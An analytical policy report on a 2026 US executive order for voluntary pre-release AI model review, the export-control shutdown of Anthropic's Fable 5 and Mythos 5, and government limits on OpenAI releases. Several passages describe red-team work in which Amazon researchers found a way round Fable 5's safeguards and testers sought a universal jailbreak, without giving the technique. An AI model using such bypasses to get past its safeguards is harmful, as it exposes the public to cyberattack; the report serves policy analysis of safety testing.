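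They had some reason to think that Republican voters agreed with them. Kahn cites a poll in which 79% of these voters favoured government testing of AI models before release, and 87% favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, published the poll the day after the cancellation. The 79% figure is harder to dismiss than the 87% figure, which probably exaggerates the demand for a general licensing system because respondents who are asked about a model that already poses a national security threat are likely to support blocking it.

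### Would a voluntary review stay voluntary?

Sacks objected mainly that developers would come to need the government's approval in practice, even if the order did not require it. He also told Trump that a future administration could abuse the system, pointing to the stricter AI rules Biden had introduced. White House officials replied that the order would not bind a future administration.

That reply is weaker than it seems, because the clause ruling out a licensing requirement would not bind a future administration either. A successor who wanted compulsory review would inherit a working benchmark, trained staff and companies already used to handing over their models. But a president would still almost certainly need a new statute to run a full licensing system. The order could plausibly have made informal pressure easier, by creating a review that a developer would have to refuse openly.

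Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary programme can become a template for a mandatory one, but think the cyber threat is serious enough to justify the risk. They also argue that the government remained involved in AI releases after the order was cancelled. The cancellation left in place what Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, had called the "opaque and essentially lawless" alternative, in which officials get access through back channels on terms that change from case to case.

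The treatment of Mythos that spring supports Ball's view. Kahn calls it "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model, and notes that officials had not given OpenAI's expanding programme the same scrutiny. "Licensing" is too strong a word for an objection with no known legal order behind it. But the White House objected to one company's plans and not to those of another with a model of similar ability, and it published no reasons that would let anyone judge whether the difference was fair.

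The draft would have made government access less lawless but not much less opaque. Companies would have had a known procedure and a maximum length for that access, but the benchmark would have stayed classified and the detailed terms would have depended on negotiation. Frazier and Rozenshtein have a stronger argument about timing. They warn that if someone uses a newly released model in a major attack, a government without a procedure will improvise one under pressure and probably overreach. They also suggest that large companies may hesitate to adopt new models if nobody has examined the risks, but they offer no evidence that this was happening.

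### Would it cost the United States its lead?

Sacks told Trump that reviews would slow American companies down and let China win the AI race. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who has advised a Senate committee on AI, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models first was a "reasonable idea" but could greatly reduce innovation and speed.

How much harm a 90-day wait would do depends partly on how far ahead the American companies were. If Chinese models were about six months from advanced cyber capabilities, as Sacks had estimated, the wait would take up half of the period in which only American models had them. If they were a year or more away, as Anthropic's Jack Clark had forecast, it would take up a quarter at most.

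But these fractions measure only the delay in release, not in development. A company can train its next model while the NSA tests the current one, and its own engineers can keep using the current one. The delay would reduce sales and make customers wait. Some administration officials also cited China as a reason for a review, not against one, saying that without it China could manipulate the new models to launch attacks on the United States. Releasing a cyber-capable model early gives adversaries earlier access to it too.

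Sacks also raised the more practical concern that the order could delay small updates to existing models. The drafters answered that 90 days was only a maximum and that the review would not delay minor updates. They were right about the maximum, but nothing in the draft supported their assurance about updates. It did not explain when a revised model became a new one, so developers would have had to rely on the agencies to write an exemption later.

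### Could officials handle the queue, and would they play favourites?

Neil Chilson counted six model releases in three months. If all six had qualified and each developer had allowed the full 90 days, the government would have been reviewing about six models at any one time, compared with about two if each had allowed 30 days.

A shortage of testers would have harmed the companies less than Chilson's argument suggests. The window closed after a fixed number of days whether or not the tests had finished, so a backlog would have made the reviews less thorough but could not have delayed a model indefinitely. Less thorough reviews are a problem for public safety and a reason to set the threshold high and pay for more staff, but they are not much of a reason to have no review.

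The complaint about favouritism concerned the joint selection of trusted partners, which Frazier and Rozenshtein considered a drawback worth accepting. Officials were already influencing the choice of partners informally, as Anthropic had found in April. Published criteria for choosing partners would have been the sensible answer, but neither version of the order required them.

Frazier and Rozenshtein suspected that opponents really objected to the government having any settled role, since the draft was about as mild as an order on the subject could be. This is probably true of some opponents, but it fits Sacks less well because he accepted nearly the same document twelve days later.

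### How the order came back

On the day of the cancellation, a federal official told the Post that the order was "not dead". Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, worked with Bessent and Cairncross to revive it, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off a decision forever, because their models would only become more powerful.

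Officials worked through the last weekend of May and met at the White House on Monday 1 June. Wiles and Bessent attended, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump concluded that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window and approved the order that night. Aides finished the text on Tuesday morning, and Axios's industry sources said negotiations were still going on at that point. Trump signed the order the same day in private, without the executives he had invited in May.

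A person familiar with the matter told WIRED that the signing also freed Bessent to explore a similar framework for advanced AI with China, an idea that had been on hold until the administration settled its domestic policy. If talks with China produced such a framework, it would weaken the objection that only American companies had to wait.

### The signed text and the draft

Executive Order 14409 has the same title and five sections as the leaked draft. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes two substantive changes to the draft, both in Section 3. The other differences are editorial.

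| Provision | May draft | Signed order | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days | Cuts the maximum by two-thirds |
| Commerce Department's part in the consultation | Director of NIST | Secretary of Commerce, through the Director of NIST | Brings in the head of the department |
| Whom developers approach about a model | "U.S. Government" | "Federal Government" | None |
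| Who gets help with cybersecurity tools | "Federal agencies", states and others | "agencies", states and others, with the term defined in Section 1 | None apparent |
| Numbering of the developers' three options | Two items marked (ii) | Items marked (i) to (iii) | Corrects an error |

The rules on the threshold, the choice of partners, the clearinghouse and criminal enforcement did not change in substance, and the clause against licensing is identical.

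Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured the 30-day window, a voluntary framework and an agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models. The article also credits Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, with pushing for the clause against licensing. All of these except the 30-day window were already in the leaked draft, so the delay did not add them. Sacks and Baasch may well have won them earlier in the spring, or defended them in the final talks against officials who wanted mandatory testing. Axios was wrong to describe the May version as having "stricter requirements", because neither text required a developer to submit anything.

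Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist at BGR and former counsel to Vance, called the shorter window a "minor win" for the technology industry. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he notes that the government would still set the standard for a covered model and help choose the partners, and that the fear remained that a voluntary system would become mandatory. Cooksey wrote that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". That judgement assumes Sacks wanted to stop the order. If he mainly wanted a shorter window, as he had told the drafters, he largely got it.

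The reduction to 30 days also made the purpose of the review somewhat clearer, because a shorter period favours testing a model over giving agencies time to repair their own systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the period was shorter than some in the industry had expected. The reduction may have been a reasonable compromise, because developers could refuse to take part, and a 30-day review that every company joins protects the public better than a 90-day review that the fastest developers avoid.

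In a smaller change, the signed order gave the commerce secretary a formal right to be consulted on setting up the framework. Commerce had spent May fighting the intelligence agencies over who should test models, but the order gave it no role beyond consultation and, like the draft, does not mention CAISI.

### First reactions

Sacks praised the order the day it was signed. He wrote on X that some people feared it "could morph into an 'FDA for AI'", but that it expressly forbade a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Anthropic called it "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI" and offered to help carry it out.

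CSIS analysts doubted that the order would change much. The leading developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the analysts thought the order largely extended existing practice to more agencies. They thought concern about Mythos had barely changed the administration's approach, and that the delay confirmed how much influence technology executives had. They called the order a "tentative step in the right direction" but warned that light regulation could hurt the industry it was meant to help, because AI companies' high valuations depend on people using their products, and polls showed that the public was sceptical and wanted federal regulation.

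CAISI's agreements already covered testing, but two provisions were new. The NSA would set a classified threshold, and officials would be invited to help choose a model's first users. If the agencies used these provisions, a release like Project Glasswing would work quite differently.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, was more worried about whether the agencies could do the work. CISA had lost nearly all its senior career officials and a third of its staff, had no Senate-confirmed leader, and faced a proposed budget cut of $700 million. The NSA had avoided deep staff cuts but had lost leaders in a political purge the year before. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the institute also asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out before testing was complete, or if testers and developers disagreed about how to fix a problem. The developer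 could apparently release the model anyway, but would know that the government might retaliate. The institute wanted Congress to set testing standards and settle who was in charge.

These criticisms are better than other critics' complaint, relayed by Ars Technica, that the order was performative, because even a sincere order can fail for lack of money. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money to run the new clearinghouse in the 2027 budget year. According to its briefing, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the time is too short.

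According to the briefing, collecting sensitive details about models and unpatched flaws also makes a government a more attractive target for hackers. Participating companies might also face more searching questions about how they built their models, what data they used and what their own red-teaming had found. Some would be reluctant to answer, and the order left the agencies to negotiate protections that would reassure them.

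### OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper dated the day of the signing, welcomed the order and asked for something stronger. The web announcement, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), is dated a day later. Aides finished the order only on the morning of the signing, so OpenAI must have prepared most of the paper in advance, more as a plan for what Congress should do next than as a reply to the signed text.

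The paper proposes that Congress make CAISI a permanent body with proper funding, access to classified computers and the freedom to hire quickly. Once CAISI was ready, the law would require developers to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. The evaluators would test what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked, then judge the risk of the system as customers would use it. They could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

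A legal deadline would also bind CAISI. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would directly address the worry about a queue, but it gives developers little reason to care if CAISI stays underfunded. OpenAI also asked for clear rules on when an updated model needed a new evaluation, which would have resolved Sacks's objection about small updates.

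The proposal differs from the signed order in several other ways. It would put a civilian body in charge instead of the NSA and make results public. Besides cyber abilities, it would cover biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of human control, and progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. Companies could let outside researchers and testing partners examine a model before or during CAISI's review, whereas the order's framework gives the government access before other trusted partners. It also calls for annual independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and enforceable penalties for companies that break the rules.

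Mandatory evaluation without a veto falls between the order's voluntary review and the licensing that Hassett had seemed to describe. It would rely heavily on publicity. A developer that released a model after a critical report from CAISI would have to defend the decision to customers, journalists and perhaps a court. It is uncertain whether that would restrain a company facing a close competitor, and the paper gives no example of publicity alone stopping a profitable release.

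The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes the proposal to a mixture of business interest and real concern about safety. Compulsory reviews would favour large companies that can afford them. They could also severely restrict cheaper Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, or shut them out of the American market.

This criticism has some merit. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with CAISI, so a mandate would burden it less than a company that had never been reviewed. The paper also proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which would hurt foreign developers unwilling to submit their models. OpenAI wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so that it would not face different rules in different states. Yet Semafor had reported in May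 that the company was lobbying for state regulation with the White House's consent.

The evaluation would apply only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to build. A Chinese developer could in principle submit a model and then sell it regardless of what CAISI concluded. The greater danger to competition is that officials might leave the threshold unchanged while ordinary models improved. The requirement would then gradually spread to smaller firms, and the audits and reports would burden them more than OpenAI. OpenAI has kept to its position, later writing in a policy statement that the United States needs "mandatory, capability-based national regulation".

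The order ruled out licensing, but within about a week Anthropic, one of the two companies whose models had prompted it, proposed more government control than OpenAI had. Its framework, published eight days after OpenAI's paper, was modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's paper, contrasts OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

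## Federal intervention in model releases in June

On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Commerce Department blocked two of the company's models under export control law rather than the new executive order. OpenAI later released a more capable GPT-5.5-Cyber, and officials did not publicly object. Before the end of the month, the White House persuaded OpenAI to withhold its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the public.

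### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and released it only to Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic said that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. It also disclosed that Britain's AISI had made progress towards one in brief testing.

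Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were stress-testing Fable 5 in the week of 11 June and found a way round some of its safeguards, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report. Amazon called administration officials that Thursday night to share the results. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

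According to David Sacks's account on X, summarised by Tom's Hardware, the administration then asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he declined. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign national access, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the letter, said a breach would bring financial and civil penalties.

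Lutnick's rule did not bar Americans from using the models, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The company could be sure of complying only by switching off both models for everyone, which it had done by 10 p.m. With a few weeks' notice, it might have been able to add citizenship checks, at least for business customers. The lack of notice therefore probably contributed as much as the rule's wording to the worldwide shutdown.

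### What officials feared

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave Anthropic no technical details. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. This repeated the earlier argument for a head start, but the government now wanted one for itself and had used the law to get it.

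The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. Sacks said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic later confirmed that Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The company gave the same task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it.

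That is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere, though Anthropic ran the test itself. The Decoder reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. But the finding could still have worried a reasonable official. A small gap in the safeguards might have been the first sign of a larger one, and Anthropic itself considered the model the best in the world at cyber tasks.

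Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026), and he named CAISI as the office that does such assessments. However, Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are right, either CAISI reached that view after the directive or officials acted for reasons other than the quality of the safeguards.

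### How the restriction ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Three days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same ability, what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who in the administration would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

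On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 again for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed blocked, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This suggests that by then officials cared more about who was using the model than about its safeguards.

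Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) credits a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside computing power for government tests.

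In the letter ending the controls, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic therefore risked another shutdown if it stopped cooperating, even though the executive order's review is voluntary for developers.

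### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can impose such a requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. It had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend the controls to AI models and access to them.

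The law applies fairly well to a model's weights. A company that sends the weights abroad is exporting technology. If it hands them to a foreign employee in California, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, because they only send a prompt over the internet and get back an answer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release of technology is a considerable stretch. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

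Commerce's best reply may be based on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough access lets a competitor rebuild much of the model, access begins to look like a transfer of the technology. The essay counters that, for ordinary software, the rules on deemed exports don't cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

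The directive was also much broader than the regulation Lutnick cited. That regulation concerns military intelligence users from listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he applied the restriction to every foreign national, so even a hospital in Canada lost access to Fable 5. The company Legion Legaltech sued in Washington on 23 June to challenge the directive. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

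### The GPT-5.5-Cyber update of 22 June

While Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, OpenAI replaced the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber with a full version. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the new version was both more permissive and more capable than GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, it scored 39.5%, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. An agency applying the executive order's threshold would now have had good reason to test the Cyber version separately.

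The comparison with Anthropic's model comes from a different test, CyberGym. An AI agent gets a program's source code and a written description of a known flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. *CyberGym* (2025) collects 1,507 such flaws from 188 software projects, and the best systems solved about 20% of them when it came out. The updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*.

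If both companies ran the whole set, the difference is about 27 flaws. That is too few to show which model was more dangerous, especially since reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. But it does raise the question of why the government had shut down one model and said nothing about the other. The White House did not answer when Axios asked, and several explanations have been offered since.

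OpenAI gave the update only to vetted defenders, whereas anyone could use Fable 5. This may explain why Fable 5 worried officials more, but it does not explain why Lutnick also blocked Mythos 5, which only Glasswing partners could use. GPT-5.5, which was on sale to the public at the time, scored 81.8% on CyberGym, two points below Mythos 5.

Better safeguards are another possible explanation. OpenAI says it paired GPT-5.5-Cyber with stronger identity checks, monitoring and limits on what each user could do, but the evidence for this is its own description. CAISI's reported praise for the safeguards on Fable 5 also makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's were unusually weak.

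OpenAI had also briefed the government. It wrote that its talks with officials had covered "today's announcements", and that it was working with CAISI to test GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before deployment. These claims are specific, and CAISI could have contradicted them. But Anthropic had briefed officials too, so briefings were evidently not enough to protect a developer from federal intervention. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the 9 June release and heard no objection. Anthropic says the government also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

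The last explanation is that Anthropic and the administration were on bad terms. Axios mentions reports of personality clashes between them. One of its sources, cited by The Decoder, said that officials had disliked a "lack of seriousness" in Anthropic's handling of the release, and that this may have mattered more than the security risk. Hegseth openly celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. But he did not issue the directive, and the other sources are unnamed.

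A simpler explanation fits the known facts better than any of these alone. Amazon had reported a specific bypass in Fable 5, and Anthropic, by the government's account, refused to withdraw the model. No comparable complaint about GPT-5.5-Cyber became public. Years of friction may well have made Anthropic more willing to refuse and officials more willing to punish it, but OpenAI's better relations with Washington did not protect its next model from federal intervention.

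### The request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol

On 24 June, Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for this. The request came from ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The April objection over Mythos Preview came after that model had reached its first partners.

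Axios's source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results are consistent with that. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one exploitation test while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI placed Sol below its "Critical" level for cyber capability.

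OpenAI opened the preview to around 20 organisations on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI gave differing accounts of how much power officials had over the list. In its public announcement, the company said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, but Altman wrote in a staff memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The memo is probably more accurate, since Axios's source also spoke of government-approved partners. If so, officials had gone well beyond the advisory role OpenAI offered them in April.

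OpenAI complied, but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. It had accepted the limit as the quickest way to a general release, and Fortune (2026) notes that it described its position as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But a source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* said that the government had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had just lost two products in one evening. Fear of the same treatment does not fully explain OpenAI's compliance, because Axios reported that the company had been working with officials on the release since before the directive.

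CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. The official was right about the law, since the June order rules out licensing, but the statement poorly describes what happened. OpenAI had wanted a wider launch and held it back while the government tested the model.

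The request also went beyond the order, which requires no additional delay once a model has reached its first outside partners. With GPT-5.6, officials got early access, helped choose the partners and then delayed the public release. The agencies had until the start of August to write the order's review procedure, so there was not yet a rule for the request to exceed.

### Legal basis, notice, standards and appeal

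| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber update | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a licence for any foreign access | Nothing in public | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch |
| Legal basis | Export control law, on a contested reading | None needed | None claimed |
| Notice | A request to fix or withdraw, then a letter with immediate effect | OpenAI briefed officials beforehand | A request before launch, after earlier briefings |
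| Stated standard | Risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models | None | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
| Way to appeal | Apply for a licence, negotiate or sue | Nothing to appeal | No formal route, though OpenAI could refuse |

Neither standard in the table would help a developer plan a release. Almost any capable model carries some risk of use by a foreign intelligence service, and Lutnick did not say how much risk was too much. "Mythos-like" at least refers to abilities that a test could measure, but GPT-5.5 might also have met that standard, and it had gone on sale without any known request for delay.

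Anthropic's routes of appeal were weak. The 2018 statute exempts most export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court, though a judge can probably still hear a claim that Commerce exceeded its powers. Kessler told the House committee that, unlike a licence application, an "is informed" letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. His answer left open whether Lutnick could skip the consultation the statute requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology to control, which is what the four House members had asked about.

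The government had made a request of OpenAI. This was the milder measure, but it was harder to contest because a court cannot review a request.

### Rozenshtein's argument and the government's case

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published three days after the directive, argues that the government may well have the power to do this but has no rules for using it. Rozenshtein considers export controls a more plausible basis than the one behind the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation. Even so, Lutnick acted by letter, without a standard and on disputed facts, against a company that was fighting the administration in court. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress must write the standards and the procedure before Washington switches models on and off for national security.

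Anthropic objected to the way Lutnick had used the power, but did not dispute that the government should have such a power. In an essay that month, Amodei had called for one that relied on outside assessments and included protection against political favouritism.

The weakest part of Rozenshtein's argument is the legal premise. He wrote a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and one of his theories was that Commerce might treat a model's dangerous answers as controlled technology. The letter restricted the models themselves and mentioned no particular outputs, which makes that theory less useful to the government. But if the Harvard essay is right that the legal authority is weaker than he thought, his conclusion becomes stronger, because Anthropic obeyed within hours, before any court could have ruled on whether it had to.

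The best argument in the government's favour is the need for speed. Officials had a warning from a credible company about a model already on public sale, and writing a regulation takes months. BIS has "is informed" letters for this kind of situation. Sacks said the administration acted reluctantly and only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. The controls ended within three weeks, once there was a fix, and a short emergency order is easier to defend than a permanent licensing system.

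The need for speed does not explain why the order had to cover every foreign national, or why Lutnick still gave no general standard when he lifted it. The order's benefit is also doubtful if other public models could do what Amazon had shown. The shutdown took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to repair software, and it did nothing about foreign models. By late June two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

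*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the American approach with the European Union's. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, but under powers set out in a published law. Each American developer had to bargain with officials separately, and a company already in trouble with the government had little room to refuse. Investors disliked the uncertainty too. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

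Sacks had defended the directive against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned on X that the country would depart from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". By the end of June two developers had waited for the government's approval, much as he had feared in May. The government pressured Anthropic under a 2018 statute, which the order's clause against licensing does not cover. When a congressman asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary route.

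## The unpublished review framework and the company accord, August to December

When Kessler spoke in July, the agencies were still writing the voluntary framework he wanted companies to follow. The June order gave them until 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that a White House official announced on Monday 3 August that they had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day the White House briefed companies on the framework, and it emerged that there was no plan to publish it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed people who attended the briefing or heard accounts of it.

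### The briefing of 4 August

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft took part. Accounts differ on who else did. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) mentions "a variety of smaller companies", but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room. Both may be right, because the White House held more than one meeting that day.

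It is also unclear how much the largest developers knew beforehand. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But on the morning of the briefing, Semafor reported that these three and Meta had yet to see the details. Perhaps they had commented on an early version and not seen the final one. Mitchell reported that some people in the industry felt afterward that officials had given little guidance on how the reviews would work, while others accepted that the framework would have to change with the technology.

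### What counts as a covered model

People briefed on the meetings told Axios that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. Closed-source here means the developer does not publish the model's weights. The other two terms have no clear definition.

The June order had used a different test, defining a covered frontier model as one whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that is still classified. Nobody has explained how the two tests relate. The three conditions might be a rough guide to which models the NSA should test, or they might be additional requirements. In the second case, an open model could pass the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the review. Officials would then have narrowed the order in a document the public cannot read, the kind of change the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had warned about.

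Axios also reported that the government would keep a model in a high-security environment during the 30 days and log in detail who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration, not just one agency, would take part in the review.

Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" but didn't specify whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's staff. If so, the rule would close a gap in many earlier proposals, which ignored what companies do with a model internally before they release it. It would also make a review much more burdensome, because a company's engineers might lose the use of their best model for up to a month. But the order told the agencies to write rules on insider risk and confidentiality for the period when the government has access, so the limit may well apply to government employees.

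Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This makes the results more accurate but leaves developers little time to fix problems before launch.

### The exclusion of open models

The framework excludes open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and modify them. According to Axios, it also contains a clause stating that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. Mitchell reported that officials told companies the framework might include open models later.

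This is a large gap for a security review. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours because it controlled access to the model. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

A practical argument for the exclusion is that the open models that worry Washington most come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have little reason to volunteer for an American review. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

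This does not explain why the administration left out American open models. Nvidia is one of their main developers, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick the week before the briefing. The timing invites suspicion, but there is no public evidence that Huang asked for the exclusion or that the meetings led to it.

### The complaint of smaller developers

Some developers of open models told Nolan that the exclusion could hurt them, even though they face fewer obstacles than the companies they are trying to catch, because customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. They did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, or what would happen if they did. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry fears that companies outside the briefing would stay out of the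 reviews because they knew too little about them.

In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The policy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarises their argument that secrecy strengthens the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains.

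They are clearly right about the information. A small company cannot plan for a review whose terms only its larger rivals have read, and publishing the terms would be little burden to the government. The fear about customers is more speculative. Buyers can hardly favour reviewed models while neither the government nor the developers have to disclose which models took part, though a developer may advertise its participation, and the largest companies are best placed to do so.

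### GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview under the August definition

GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Mythos Preview reached their first users months before the framework existed. Both meet the first condition of the August definition because they are closed-source, but the other two conditions are harder to apply.

Mythos Preview was surely state-of-the-art in April, when it became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack. GPT-5.5-Cyber's status is less clear, because it came a month later and only roughly matched Mythos Preview. It would qualify if "state-of-the-art" includes every model near the front, but perhaps not if it means only the leader. Both companies had stronger models by August, so the answer also depends on whether officials compare a model with its rivals at its launch or later.

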